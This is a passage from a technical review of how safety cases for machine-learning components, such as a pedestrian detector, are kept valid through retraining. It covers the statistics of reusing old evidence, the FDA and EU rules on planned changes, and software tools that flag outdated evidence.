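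These replies are more convincing when authors are careless than when they are under pressure to obtain approval. The Nimrod case had an entry for the fatal hazard, and the entry's status showed that the work was unfinished. An additional box would have helped only if a reviewer had read the entry and refused to sign. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and most of his remedies concern who writes and owns them. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that organisations often lack people with the skills to challenge a case.

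### What has been tested with reviewers

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* calls for evidence on how, in what circumstances and to what extent safety case methods meet their users' needs. There is little such evidence for the reading aids. CERN's experts reviewed the content of the collider's case, but the published findings concern its cost and the doubts it revealed. Gohar and colleagues report from their own experience that reviewers could understand the cards, and leave user studies to future work.

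Researchers could test an aid directly by planting known faults in a case, giving it to two groups of reviewers, one with the aid and one without, and comparing how many faults each group finds in the same time. To test the objection to templates, they would have to plant some faults inside the template's boxes and others that no box covers. If the critics are right, reviewers with the template will find more of the faults inside the boxes than reviewers without it, but fewer of the others.

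## How much evidence carries over when a model is retrained?

If version 4 of the pedestrian detector meets its contract, the engineers can leave the brake module unchanged, but nearly everything in the detector module is still about version 3. That module contains a training log, test results and perhaps two years of driving without a collision. Under current practice, the developer would repeat the whole AMLAS process for version 4 and again for version 5. The expense may lead a company to delay retraining that would make the vehicle safer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use some of the old evidence to support the new version.

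### Repeating only part of the work

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, the York researchers behind AMLAS, propose transfer assurance in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They describe three stages: initial development, change analysis and redevelopment.

In the first stage, developers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS. They then search the case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed, and set up monitors for them. In one example, a component classifies objects with an accuracy of 0.87, and the developers assume that the system encounters a certain class of object once in 10 hours of operation. If 13% of these encounters lead to an error, the system makes one error in about 77 hours. If the encounters become five times as frequent, it makes one in about 15 hours, even though the model is as accurate as before. A monitor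 therefore counts how often the model reports this class and alerts the developers when the rate shifts. The count relies on the model's own output, so if the model began to overlook these objects, they could seem rarer than they are.

Change analysis starts when a monitor raises an alert or when a developer wants a better model. Picardi and colleagues expect people to do this analysis, because it takes judgement to see how a change affects the safety argument. Retraining is only one possible response. If a speech recogniser trained on adult voices starts to receive children's voices, the operator could instead restrict it to adults and narrow the scope of the safety case to match.

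If the team does retrain, it chooses the training method and the assurance work together. This approach follows the pattern of transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a trained network and train only some layers on new data. The hope is that a smaller retraining will leave less of the case to redo. In the redevelopment stage, the team retrains the model, repeats only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and updates the monitors. For example, if it adds a new subclass of object, it has to justify how it collected and labelled the new images, but may not need to justify the old ones again.

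### What survives a partial retraining

This plan is weak because a network's outputs can change even when part of the network is frozen. Suppose the developer keeps the first 20 layers of the pedestrian detector and retrains the last three on images that include wheelchair users. Every image still passes through the three retrained layers, so version 4 may miss a walking adult whom version 3 recognised. The first 20 layers compute what they did before, but no claim in the safety case is about those layers alone, and the claim about recognition (G2) is about the final output.

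Evidence about the task and the data therefore carries over to a retrained model much better than evidence about the model's behavior. The table shows how this applies to the pedestrian detector.

| Evidence for version 3 | Same network, retrained with extra images | New type of network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Carry over after a check | Mostly carry over if the task and outputs are the same |
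| Justification of the old training images | Carries over for images still in use | Carries over if the new network needs the same kind of data |
| Test images | Carry over if nobody has trained on them | Carry over if they can still reveal the likely failures |
| Test results | Need repeating | Need repeating |
| Timing measurements | Need a quick confirmation | Need repeating |
| Record of safe driving | Counts for something if version 4 is probably no worse | Counts for less, because the two versions may fail differently |
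| Tests of a separate radar monitor | Carry over, but not the tests of monitor and detector together | The same |

Picardi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no strategy "for partial assurance of incrementally learnt models". They also had no guidance on when a team should gather new data, label subclasses or restrict the system's use, and they had not yet tried the process on a real system.

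Later work has reduced the gap for some narrowly defined properties. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that searches for a region of weight settings around the current ones in which the model still meets a stated performance specification, then restricts training to that region. A region containing only the current weights is trivially safe but allows no update, so the method is useful only if it finds a larger one. The guarantee is probabilistic and limited to the specification. For example, a guarantee on the miss rate for the old test images does not protect wheelchair users who are absent from those images.

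Research on robots and vehicles has not produced a general answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions. Some of these systems can identify which component no longer fits the environment and retrain only that one. The survey treats whether the changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim as a separate question, and finds little direct evidence for automatic re-certification. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a robot's skill may transfer to a new setting when the evidence for its safety does not. It describes one method that offers a guarantee after a transfer, but only if the old and new settings allow compatible actions and a mapping between their states preserves the safety conditions. Showing that both requirements hold is new assurance work.

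### The price of starting again

If no test results carry over, the developer can calculate how many new tests each release needs. Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and the developer wants 95% confidence in this without allowing any misses in the test. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 passes n independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ. The developer needs the smallest n for which

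0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

and that is 2,995. A detector at the limit, or worse, would then have at most a 5% chance of passing.

The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the strictness of the requirement. A limit of one failure in a thousand takes 2,995 tests, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Even at the one-in-a-thousand limit, a developer who retrains every month and starts from zero each time has to run 35,940 tests a year.

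Some tests are easier to repeat on a retrained model than others. Running a new model on 2,995 stored images takes minutes, and the developer can use the same images for every version as long as nobody trains on them or keeps adjusting the model until it passes. For encounters with pedestrians on real streets, the developer has to collect new evidence for each version. The stored images gradually become less useful, because engineers who study each version's misses tend to fix those particular misses.

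A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A detector that misses 0.4 pedestrians per 1,000, well within the limit, has about a 70% chance of missing at least one in 2,995 test cases. Allowing one miss raises the number of test cases needed to about 4,740.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty video frames of one pedestrian, for example, are closer to one independent test than to thirty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can include doubt about independence in the calculation.

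### Giving the old version's record some weight

Two years of safe driving with version 3 must be some evidence about the safety of version 4, but it is hard to tell how much. The strictest rule is in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which lets developers count past operation only if the system and its operating conditions are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do.

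*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) sets out what an assessor has to believe to use the old system's record. It considers a plant that replaces one safety system with another built for the same job in the same environment. It measures reliability by the probability that a system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. The assessor states how confident they are that the old system's failure probability is below some figure, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse.

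Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor for only the two statements above, then calculate the worst result compatible with them. Bayesian statistics, which updates beliefs in the light of evidence, would normally require the assessor to say how likely every possible pair of failure probabilities was before the tests. Few people could justify such detailed beliefs.

In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The figures give the worst-case expected number of failures per 1,000 demands for a new system that has passed all its tests.

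| Tests passed by the new system | Assessor 90% confident that it is no worse | Assessor certain that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.9 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before any tests, doubt is very costly. An assessor with 10% doubt has not ruled out that the new system fails every time, so the worst case includes that possibility. Ten successful tests all but eliminate it. After 1,000 tests, the figure has almost reached the one for the old system. (It is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, so it is a weaker statement than the 95% confidence that 2,995 tests provide.)

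The figure then stops improving, and even a million successful tests would not bring it below 1 in 1,000. The assessor has assumed only that the new system is no worse than the old one and that the old one's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, so both rates could be exactly 1 in 1,000. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to justify a belief that the old system may be much better than that limit. An assessor can sometimes argue that simple shutdown software in a nuclear plant may contain no faults at all, but nobody could argue this for a pedestrian detector with recorded misses.

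The assessor could instead use the old system's history to estimate how likely each failure probability is. Even then, the old evidence reduces the number of tests required only if the assessor is nearly certain that the new system is no worse, and otherwise can increase it. Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with the standard formula for claims made with 99% confidence. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, their method requires 100,000 successful tests to claim a failure probability of 0.000114, while the standard formula requires only 40,394. If the assessor is certain, 100,000 tests are enough to claim 0.0000263, while the standard formula requires about 175,000.

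### Why the old record can mislead

Littlewood and colleagues prove that treating the new version as if it were the old one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain the new version is better. The shortcut is tempting because it seems cautious to assume no improvement.

For example, suppose the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. An assessor assumes the new version's rate is also one of these two, and the new version then passes 1,000 tests. A system that failed 1 time in 100 would almost never pass them all, so the assessor concludes that the new version's rate is almost certainly 1 in 10,000.

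But suppose retraining would cut a failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and leave a rate of 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The new version is then never worse than the old one, but the improvement can make a poor model just good enough to pass the tests. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing them all. Even after the new version passes, there is a 29% chance that its true rate is 1 in 1,000, and its expected rate is 3.6 in 10,000 instead of about 1 in 10,000.

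### Where confidence in an improvement comes from

Everything so far depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this confidence. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made things worse in the past. If a developer's records showed that 3 of the last 20 retrainings had increased the miss rate, 85% would be a reasonable starting estimate of confidence that the next one won't.

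Some changes justify much more confidence than others. Suppose engineers leave the old system as it is and add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safe action. Barring side effects, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too, so engineers can conclude that its failure rate is no higher without knowing either rate.

Retraining guarantees no such relationship, because the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. The developer of the pedestrian detector could restore the relationship by keeping version 3 in the vehicle, adding a second network trained on wheelchair users, and braking if either one reports a person. The pair would recognise everyone whom version 3 recognised. It would probably also brake unnecessarily more often, and the second network would use time on the vehicle's computer, so the developer would need new evidence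 for the claim about delay (G3).

Salako and colleagues also show how poor the results of using the old record can be when the stated beliefs are limited. They calculate how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to support 95% confidence in at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. With no earlier record, but 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than this, it needs 75.5 million miles. A second calculation assumes that the company has already driven in city A and is 95% confident that city B is no more dangerous.

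A short record in city A raises the requirement for city B above 75.5 million miles. In the worst case, a car that is safe in B is unsafe in A, so good results in A count as evidence against its safety in B. A record of between about 10 million and a billion miles in A generally reduces the requirement. A much longer one raises it again without limit, because the company's stated beliefs do not rule out a car that is superb in A but just bad enough in B to miss the target. If the company were only 80% confident about city B, the miles in A would never help, according to the researchers' formula.

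Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such worst cases absurd. They answer that the assessor should then produce the evidence that rules them out. For a retrained model, the obvious evidence is a direct comparison of the old and new versions.

### Equal totals, different failures

Suppose a developer runs two versions of a road-sign detector on the same 10,000 test images, and each version fails on 20. The table shows how the failures overlap in this invented example.

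| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,965 | 15 |
| **Old version fails** | 15 | 5 |

The total number of failures is unchanged, but 15 of the new version's 20 failures are on images that the old version handled correctly. Suppose 12 of those 15 images show stop signs partly covered in snow. If the test set has 60 such images and the old version failed on only one, which the new version also gets wrong, then the failure rate on these images rises from about 2% to 22%. The new version would be much worse for a town with long winters.

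The old version's record of safe winter driving also no longer applies, although the overall failure rate suggests it does. Any other part of the safety case that depends on which signs the detector misses needs rechecking. For instance, a map of known stop signs may include the signs the old version missed but not the ones the new version misses.

A larger overlap in failures also lets the developer compare the versions more precisely. With 15 failures gained and 15 lost, the measured difference is zero, but its 95% margin of error is about 11 failures per 10,000 in either direction, so the new version could be failing about 50% more often than the old one. If the versions had shared 18 of their 20 failures, the margin would have been only about 4. The developer would also have had a better reason to let old evidence count, because the versions would have failed on mostly the same images.

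### Arguing from one version to the next

Lee and colleagues include an argument pattern for this situation in their template library. The top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and it has three supporting arguments:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for changing the system and, if necessary, going back to the previous version.
- The new version shows no statistically significant deterioration on safety tests compared with the previous version or another system.
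- Safety measurements from operation stay within limits that the developer declared beforehand.

The developer also records who revalidated and approved the updated case. Every item of evidence needs a timestamp and automatic links to earlier versions. Lee and colleagues did not try this pattern in their tender study.

The second argument, as worded, is flawed because it is easier to pass the less a developer tests. A small test rarely finds a significant difference. If a new version fails 4 times in 1,000 cases and the old one failed twice, a test of 500 cases will typically show two failures against one, which is not a significant difference.

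A sounder rule, as in Lee and colleagues' pattern for comparisons, requires the developer to show that any deterioration is within a limit set in advance. For the road-sign detector, the developer might accept at most 5 extra failures per 10,000 images. The test of 10,000 images could not show this, because its margin of error is 11 failures. With the same overlap between failures, the developer would need about 46,000 images.

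Even that rule applies only to totals. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained algorithm has "the same level of performance as the old version", and the two road-sign detectors would satisfy this. A developer can add a check on individual cases. People could review fifteen new failures one by one and would soon notice the snow. The developer could also list situations where no new failure is acceptable, such as a person directly in front of the vehicle.

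Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline over several retrainings, so the developer also needs a justified baseline and a fixed limit.

### Approving changes before they happen

Even when a developer has good evidence for a new version, a regulator may take months to review that version. Some regulators therefore let developers describe certain changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The review of the first version then covers those changes too.

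In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The device must be safe and effective even without those changes.

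The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is in force, and the FDA has authorised devices with such plans.

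Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on scans from a third make, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of strokes in a test set that the training team has never seen. Under this plan, the company can release a version that finds 92% of them but not one that finds 88%. The plan also does not cover a version that looks for tumours as well as strokes, because that would change what the device is for.

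US law also guards against a gradual decline from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

**High-risk systems in the European Union.** Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system complies with the Act) whenever a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.

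The exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that its developer retrains in the laboratory and then installs as an update. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A planned retraining could therefore fall outside the definition even if the exception did not apply.

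The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those that are part of products already under EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 43(4) has therefore been in practical use for a few months at most, so there is little experience of how detailed a provider's plan has to be.

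Adelard's change framework is a template that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It has no legal force and gives no advance permission for changes. Its three branches set out what a safety case should argue about future changes: that the parties involved have agreed on suitable changes, that the developer implements and deploys them correctly, and that the organisation has adequate arrangements for managing change, including changes to those arrangements.

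Somebody still has to update the safety case and approve it at the end of each change. Under the framework, the team identifies early which evidence it will need and which existing items it will have to replace, so that it does not discover a missing test after the update is ready. The team can also release the new version to a few vehicles first. The fleet then contains two versions for a time, and the safety case has to show that they are safe together.

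Bloomfield and colleagues list doubts that the framework may not resolve. One is that changes may be too frequent to record properly. They suggest running the learned component behind a monitor and defining acceptable ranges for its parameters, which is close to approving changes in advance. Another doubt is whether tests after retraining can show that the change introduced no unintended behaviour. They leave this doubt unresolved in their worked diagram because the evidence may not be enough to remove it.

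### Why a new method usually falls outside the plan

A plan for future changes has to state what will change, how the developer will test it and what result is good enough. The developer can do this fairly well for a retraining with more images, because the network still draws boxes around pedestrians, the team knows from experience how it tends to fail, and the old tests are still relevant.

A new method disrupts these arrangements. If one network turns camera images directly into driving commands, it draws no boxes, so the team cannot run the planned test of how well the boxes fit the pedestrians. A new network that does draw boxes could pass every planned test and still fail in a way its predecessor never did, because the team chose the tests with the predecessor's failures in mind. Under the American and European rules, the change may also alter the device's purpose or affect compliance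 in ways that nobody assessed.

A developer could write a broader plan that permits any network that passes the tests. A regulator might reasonably accept this for a modest change, such as a slightly larger network of the same type. For a completely different method, the regulator would be approving a model that nobody had yet designed, based only on tests that might not reveal its worst failures.

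## How can software keep the argument, the evidence and the model in step?

A plan that allows monthly retraining can produce twelve versions of a model a year, and each needs a safety case that describes it. Someone has to check that the argument and the test results match the installed model. Software can do much of this checking, although most of the tools are research prototypes.

### What a version of a case has to fix

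Each version of a safety case has to record the exact argument, model, data, test code, results and approvals that belong to it. Test code is easy to overlook, but correcting a faulty test can change the score even if the model and data stay the same. Approvals can also go out of date. A reviewer approves specific wording and results, so if a colleague later edits the claim, the earlier approval does not cover the new version.

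Kelly and McDermid treated each box in the diagram as a configuration item, and newer tools do the same for the files behind the boxes. The Trustable Software Framework, an open-source project, relies on the version-control system git. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Architecture*, each statement in the argument is a file in a git repository. Each link between two statements should carry a hash, a short string computed from their content. If anyone edits either statement, the hash no longer matches.

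A reference to evidence can name an exact version of a file, or it can point to something that changes, such as the latest test run. Pointing to the latest run saves work, but the evidence in the case then changes from one day to the next. The framework therefore calls for tools that can store a "resolved graph", a snapshot of the argument and everything its references pointed to at one moment. A score attached to a statement records who judged it, what they concluded and how confident they were.

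The Eclipse Foundation's *Managing Statements for safety-related Software* requires two people other than the author who proposes a change to check and approve it, one who knows the software and one who knows the method. If an expert who scored a statement is no longer available, colleagues may set that expert's score to zero and explain why, which errs on the side of too little confidence. The reviewer should make sure that nobody discards an old score just to get round an objection.

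The software company Codethink uses the framework to manage the safety case for CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system for safety-critical equipment. Codethink's *Trustable Software Framework* (2025) reports that the certification company exida assessed the process and found that it met the relevant requirements of IEC 61508 at the second-highest of the standard's four integrity levels. CTRL OS is a real product but not a learned component, and a baseline assessment gives little evidence of how well a case can be kept up to date through frequent changes.

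### A new test set for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the developer has released version 4 of the pedestrian detector with a safety case that cites its results on test set 5. This set contains 10,000 pedestrians, hardly any of them in wheelchairs, and version 4 misses five of the 10,000. The developer now adds 400 wheelchair users to make test set 6, but does not change the model.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Methodology* treats any changed statement as "Suspect" until a person has reviewed it, and a change to the files behind a statement can have the same effect. A link becomes suspect when the statement at either end changes. The new test set therefore puts in doubt the test results (Sn1), their link to the claim about recognition (G2), and the assumption that the test images resemble pedestrians in the operating area (A1). The claim about delay (G3) and its timing measurements (Sn2) do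 not depend on these images, so they stay as they are.

The framework can also generate a report for reviewers. According to the *Trustable Compliance Report*, an unreviewed item scores zero, and a suspect link adds nothing to the score of the claim above it. A manager would therefore see the score for G2 drop sharply, and the top claim's score fall as a result, before anyone had run the new test.

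The developer then runs the test. Version 4 misses the same 5 pedestrians as before and 4 of the wheelchair users. The table shows what a reviewer might see when comparing the two versions of the case.

| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claims and assumptions | Approved | Same |
| Model | Version 4 | Same |
| Test images | Set 5, with 10,000 pedestrians | Set 6, with 10,400 pedestrians |
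| Test code | Version 12 | Same |
| Recognition results (Sn1) | 5 missed, or 0.50 per 1,000 | 9 missed, or 0.87 per 1,000; within the limit of 1 |
| Link from Sn1 to G2 | Reviewed | Suspect |
| Assumption about the test images (A1) | Reviewed | Suspect |
| Timing results (Sn2) | 0.16 seconds | Same |
| Approval of the whole case | Signed | Missing |

A reviewer who compared only the wording would find no difference. The table shows where to look but omits the most important fact, which is that version 4 misses 4 of the 400 wheelchair users, or 10 per 1,000, twenty times its miss rate on the original images. To find this out, the reviewer has to open the results and break them down by group.

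Hashes also cannot distinguish a small edit from a large one. Correcting a spelling mistake in G2 makes its links suspect, just as changing its limit from 999 to 990 would. The Eclipse Foundation expects whoever makes the correction to get those links cleared in the same change.

The people who change a test set are often data scientists, who seldom use safety engineers' tools. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts parts of the assurance case into Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. Each completed notebook records the model and data versions it used, and an assessor can rerun it. In the paper's example, a program looks for traffic-sign images whose labels are probably wrong, and a person checks and corrects the labels. The example covers only part of an argument about test data, and connecting the notebooks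 to AMLAS tools was still future work.

### A format that programs can read

To make this comparison, a program needs a link from each element of the diagram to the file it refers to. A circle in a GSN diagram contains only text, such as "Test results for model version 3 on dataset version 5", and GSN has no built-in way to connect that text to the file. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard format that adds these links. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use it.

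SACM stores the argument, the artefacts and the terminology in separate packages. An artefact, such as a set of test results, has fields for its version and date. Authors can also record the events, activities and people connected with it, such as which engineer repeated the recognition test and on what day. The terminology package holds definitions that claims can refer to. If the developer extended the definition of "pedestrian" to include people on electric scooters, a program could list every claim that uses the term.

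The first version of the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* dates from January 2013, and the latest approved version, 2.3, from October 2023 (Object Management Group, 2026). A beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026. According to a draft by the Object Management Group, it can refer to elements inside other models and covers all the concepts of GSN, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Assurance 2.0. It can also hold conflicting assessments of one case, so it could keep both a developer's and a reviewer's opinions of G2.

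A common format helps only if tools support the same version of it. Wei and colleagues found in 2019 that several tools said to support SACM had implemented version 1, which version 2 had replaced with significant changes. The standard requires a tool to import and export files correctly, but not to check whether the argument in them is good.

### Checks inside the safety case

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for developing a system around a SACM case, with a prototype tool called ACME. A short program attached to each artefact returns "true" or "false". When an engineer evaluates the case in ACME, the tool runs all these programs and marks the boxes whose evidence fails.

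One example concerns the power supply of a distance sensor on an underwater vehicle. The evidence is a spreadsheet of component failures, and the program calculates

1 − (rate of dangerous failures that no safeguard catches) / (rate of all failures in safety-related parts).

The result has to be above 0.9. In the published extract, the two rates are 8.5 and 129 failures per billion hours, which gives a result of about 0.93. Most of the failures are in the microcontroller's memory, where error correction catches 99% of them. If a designer chose a microcontroller without error correction, the result would fall to about 0.17, and ACME would mark the evidence as failing at the next evaluation.

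Other checks examine the vehicle's control logic. One sends a mathematical proof to a proof checker to confirm that the controller cannot get stuck. Another confirms that the controller slows down near obstacles by looking up the relevant transitions in a diagram of its behaviour. The article describes this as a check on transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed program looks up t4, t6 and t7. This may be only a misprint, but in a real case such a mistake could leave the box green while the program checked the wrong part of the design, so engineers have to review the checks as well.

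To measure the time saved, the researchers asked three engineers to develop the same two subsystems. One worked by hand, one used general modelling software and one used ACME.

| Subsystem | Elements in the case | By hand | General modelling software | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 98 to 110 | 505 minutes | 262 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Navigation unit | 227 to 246 | 1,143 minutes | 502 minutes | 105 minutes |

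For the power supply, the engineer working by hand spent 380 minutes checking the documents and evaluating the case, while the engineer using ACME spent 4 minutes. Some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves, since only one used each method. The experiment measured how long it took to create new cases, not update old ones.

ACME took 4.1 seconds to evaluate the researchers' largest real collection of models, which had 5,689 elements. It took 48 seconds to evaluate a thousand copies of that collection, and ran out of memory on a set about a hundred times larger than that. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a case of ordinary size. ACME's lack of version control is a more serious problem, because engineers had to remember to run the evaluation after a change.

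### Following links between repositories

Companies usually keep their code, design models, test results and safety case in different systems. Gabor Karsai's group at Vanderbilt University built a framework called CAID to track the dependencies between these artifacts. In *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues describe separate monitors for the git repositories, the design models and the GSN files, and a shared database that holds the links between these artifacts.

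A typical chain links a requirement to a system function, then to a software model, a component, a test, the test's result and finally a claim. Engineers can follow it forwards to see what a change might affect, or backwards to see what a claim depends on. For the pedestrian detector, they could trace the link between the new test images and G2 in either direction. CAID also keeps a history that users can add entries to but cannot remove them from.

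The group's example is an underwater vehicle with a new task, inspecting pipelines. The task requires a sonar, software changes, new tests and a revised argument that the vehicle will return safely before its battery runs out. In the demonstration, the links affected by a change stay marked until engineers have dealt with them. Vanderbilt University's *CAID tool framework available* describes the software as an open-source prototype. The demonstration shows that such links can connect different tools, but it does not show whether engineers miss fewer problems when they use them.

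Meijer and colleagues list complex links and simultaneous changes as open challenges. Suppose one engineer retrains the pedestrian detector while another corrects the test code. The first tests the new model with the old code, and the second tests the old model with the new code. Both sets of results are valid, but nobody has tested the new model with the new code. Software can detect this gap only if each result is stored with the version of everything used to produce it.

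### Repeating the tests that a change affects

Software that finds outdated evidence can sometimes also replace it. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this for a car that parks itself. The car's main safety requirement is that it must not collide with pedestrians while it is moving.

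The Evidential Tool Bus is a program that runs other programs and keeps track of what they produce. Engineers rewrite the argument in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One rule might be that a car is safe if its requirements are sound, its components are safe and the complete system passes its tests. Engineers then connect a testing or analysis tool to each of the lowest-level claims. The tools can run on different companies' computers, so a supplier could test a component itself and return only the evidence.

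When a requirement changes, the bus identifies which part of the argument depends on it. It always repeats the steps that use the requirement directly, such as validating it and translating it into a formal specification. If those steps produce the same output as before, later steps, such as those for individual components, may not need repeating. For example, if an engineer reworded a requirement without changing its meaning and the formal specification came out the same, the developer could avoid days of simulation. A hash of the requirement's text would only detect that the wording had changed.

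The demonstration connected one testing tool to parts of an argument for the parking system. People still had to write and check the rules by hand. Sorokin and colleagues found this manageable for simple arguments, but they expected a complete case to need many more elements and left it to future work.

The sample program that connects the testing tool adds the claim about testing to the database as soon as the tool returns its files, without checking what they contain. This tool searches for scenarios in which the car fails, so automatic repetition could keep the claim up to date even when its evidence is a list of failures. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove individual claims valid, and suggest adding a confidence score to each tool's results.

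### Comparing the case with the design

In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues check a safety case for gaps and contradictions instead of repeating tests. They replace some free-text claims with standard types of claim. A "requirement satisfied" claim, for instance, has to link to one entry in the list of requirements, so a program can identify what to check when that entry changes.

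The method is demonstrated on part of the assurance case for a system that drives a car through city intersections. The table lists five changes that trigger a warning.

| Change to the requirements | Warning |
|---|---|
| Engineers delete the requirement to detect potholes and small objects | A claim refers to a requirement that no longer exists |
| They add a requirement after deciding to use cameras at short range | No claim argues that the system meets it |
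| They add a requirement that does not derive from the safety goal | It cannot support the claim about that goal |
| They add a requirement with an unsuitable integrity level | The requirements together no longer meet the level set for the goal |
| They change "medium range zone" to "long range zone" | The verification results are out of date |

These checks cause fewer false alarms than the algorithm of Kokaly and colleagues because they respond only to particular changes in particular types of claim. For a change that no check covers, Cârlan and colleagues suggest using that algorithm. They had not yet automated checks on operating conditions, and they expect that frequent updates will have to exclude most changes to those conditions because such changes affect the whole argument.

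The method also needs requirements and designs in a form that programs can read, but many companies, especially those with older products, have only text documents. These documents may be spread across several tools, some of which do not let other programs read their contents. A company may also have to show that the checking software is reliable enough for safety work.

The deleted requirement shows what such a check leaves to people. Engineers removed it because detecting potholes and small objects made the system perform worse. The program warns that a claim now refers to nothing, and the quickest way to clear the warning is to delete the claim. The case would then be consistent, but somebody would still have to decide whether the car was safe without this ability.

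### Formulas for a factory vehicle

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* describes a method for a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake in an emergency. Corridors, speeds and equipment differ between factories, so a safety case that holds in one may fail in another. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Siemens, start with a snapshot of the installed system, its safety case and the proof behind each item of evidence. A change in the factory, a published accident report or a near-collision can then start an analysis.

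The next step is to turn each item of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula. For example, the case might claim that braking for an object that does not exist is inconvenient but not dangerous. This is true only if nothing hits the vehicle from behind. The formula, in simplified form, is

if d(t) ≥ B and the vehicle brakes for a false detection at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T.

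Here d is the distance to whatever is following, B is the longest distance the follower needs to stop, and T is the longest time the vehicle needs to stop.

Each part of the formula also has semantic tags, which are keywords such as "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If the factory buys faster forklifts, an engineer can search for "rear-agent" and find this formula among hundreds of boxes. The search would miss any assumption about forklifts that lacks the tag.

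A program can sometimes work out the effect of a change from the formulas alone. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and its camera's rate rises from 10 to 20 images per second. The longest wait for the next image falls from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds, so the vehicle travels at most 10 centimetres in that time instead of 20. If nothing else changes, the vehicle stops sooner, so the change does not weaken this part of the case.

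The formula about followers applies only when a forklift is far enough back to stop. Suppose a forklift follows at a distance of 3 metres and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop, but at 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres, so it is too close and the condition d(t) ≥ B is false. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so a program that evaluated only this formula would raise no alarm. The assurance case also needs a separate, checkable claim that followers keep their distance.

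**Three levels of repair.** What the team does next depends on how much of the case the change has undermined.

1. If every item of evidence is still valid, the team changes the stored values and closes the task. It may also repeat some tests, because the argument could have gaps.
2. If some evidence has become invalid but the argument is still suitable, the team restores the evidence, for example by collecting more data. Tools that generate test cases can automate part of this work.
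3. If the change does not fit the structure of the argument, people probably have to rework it.

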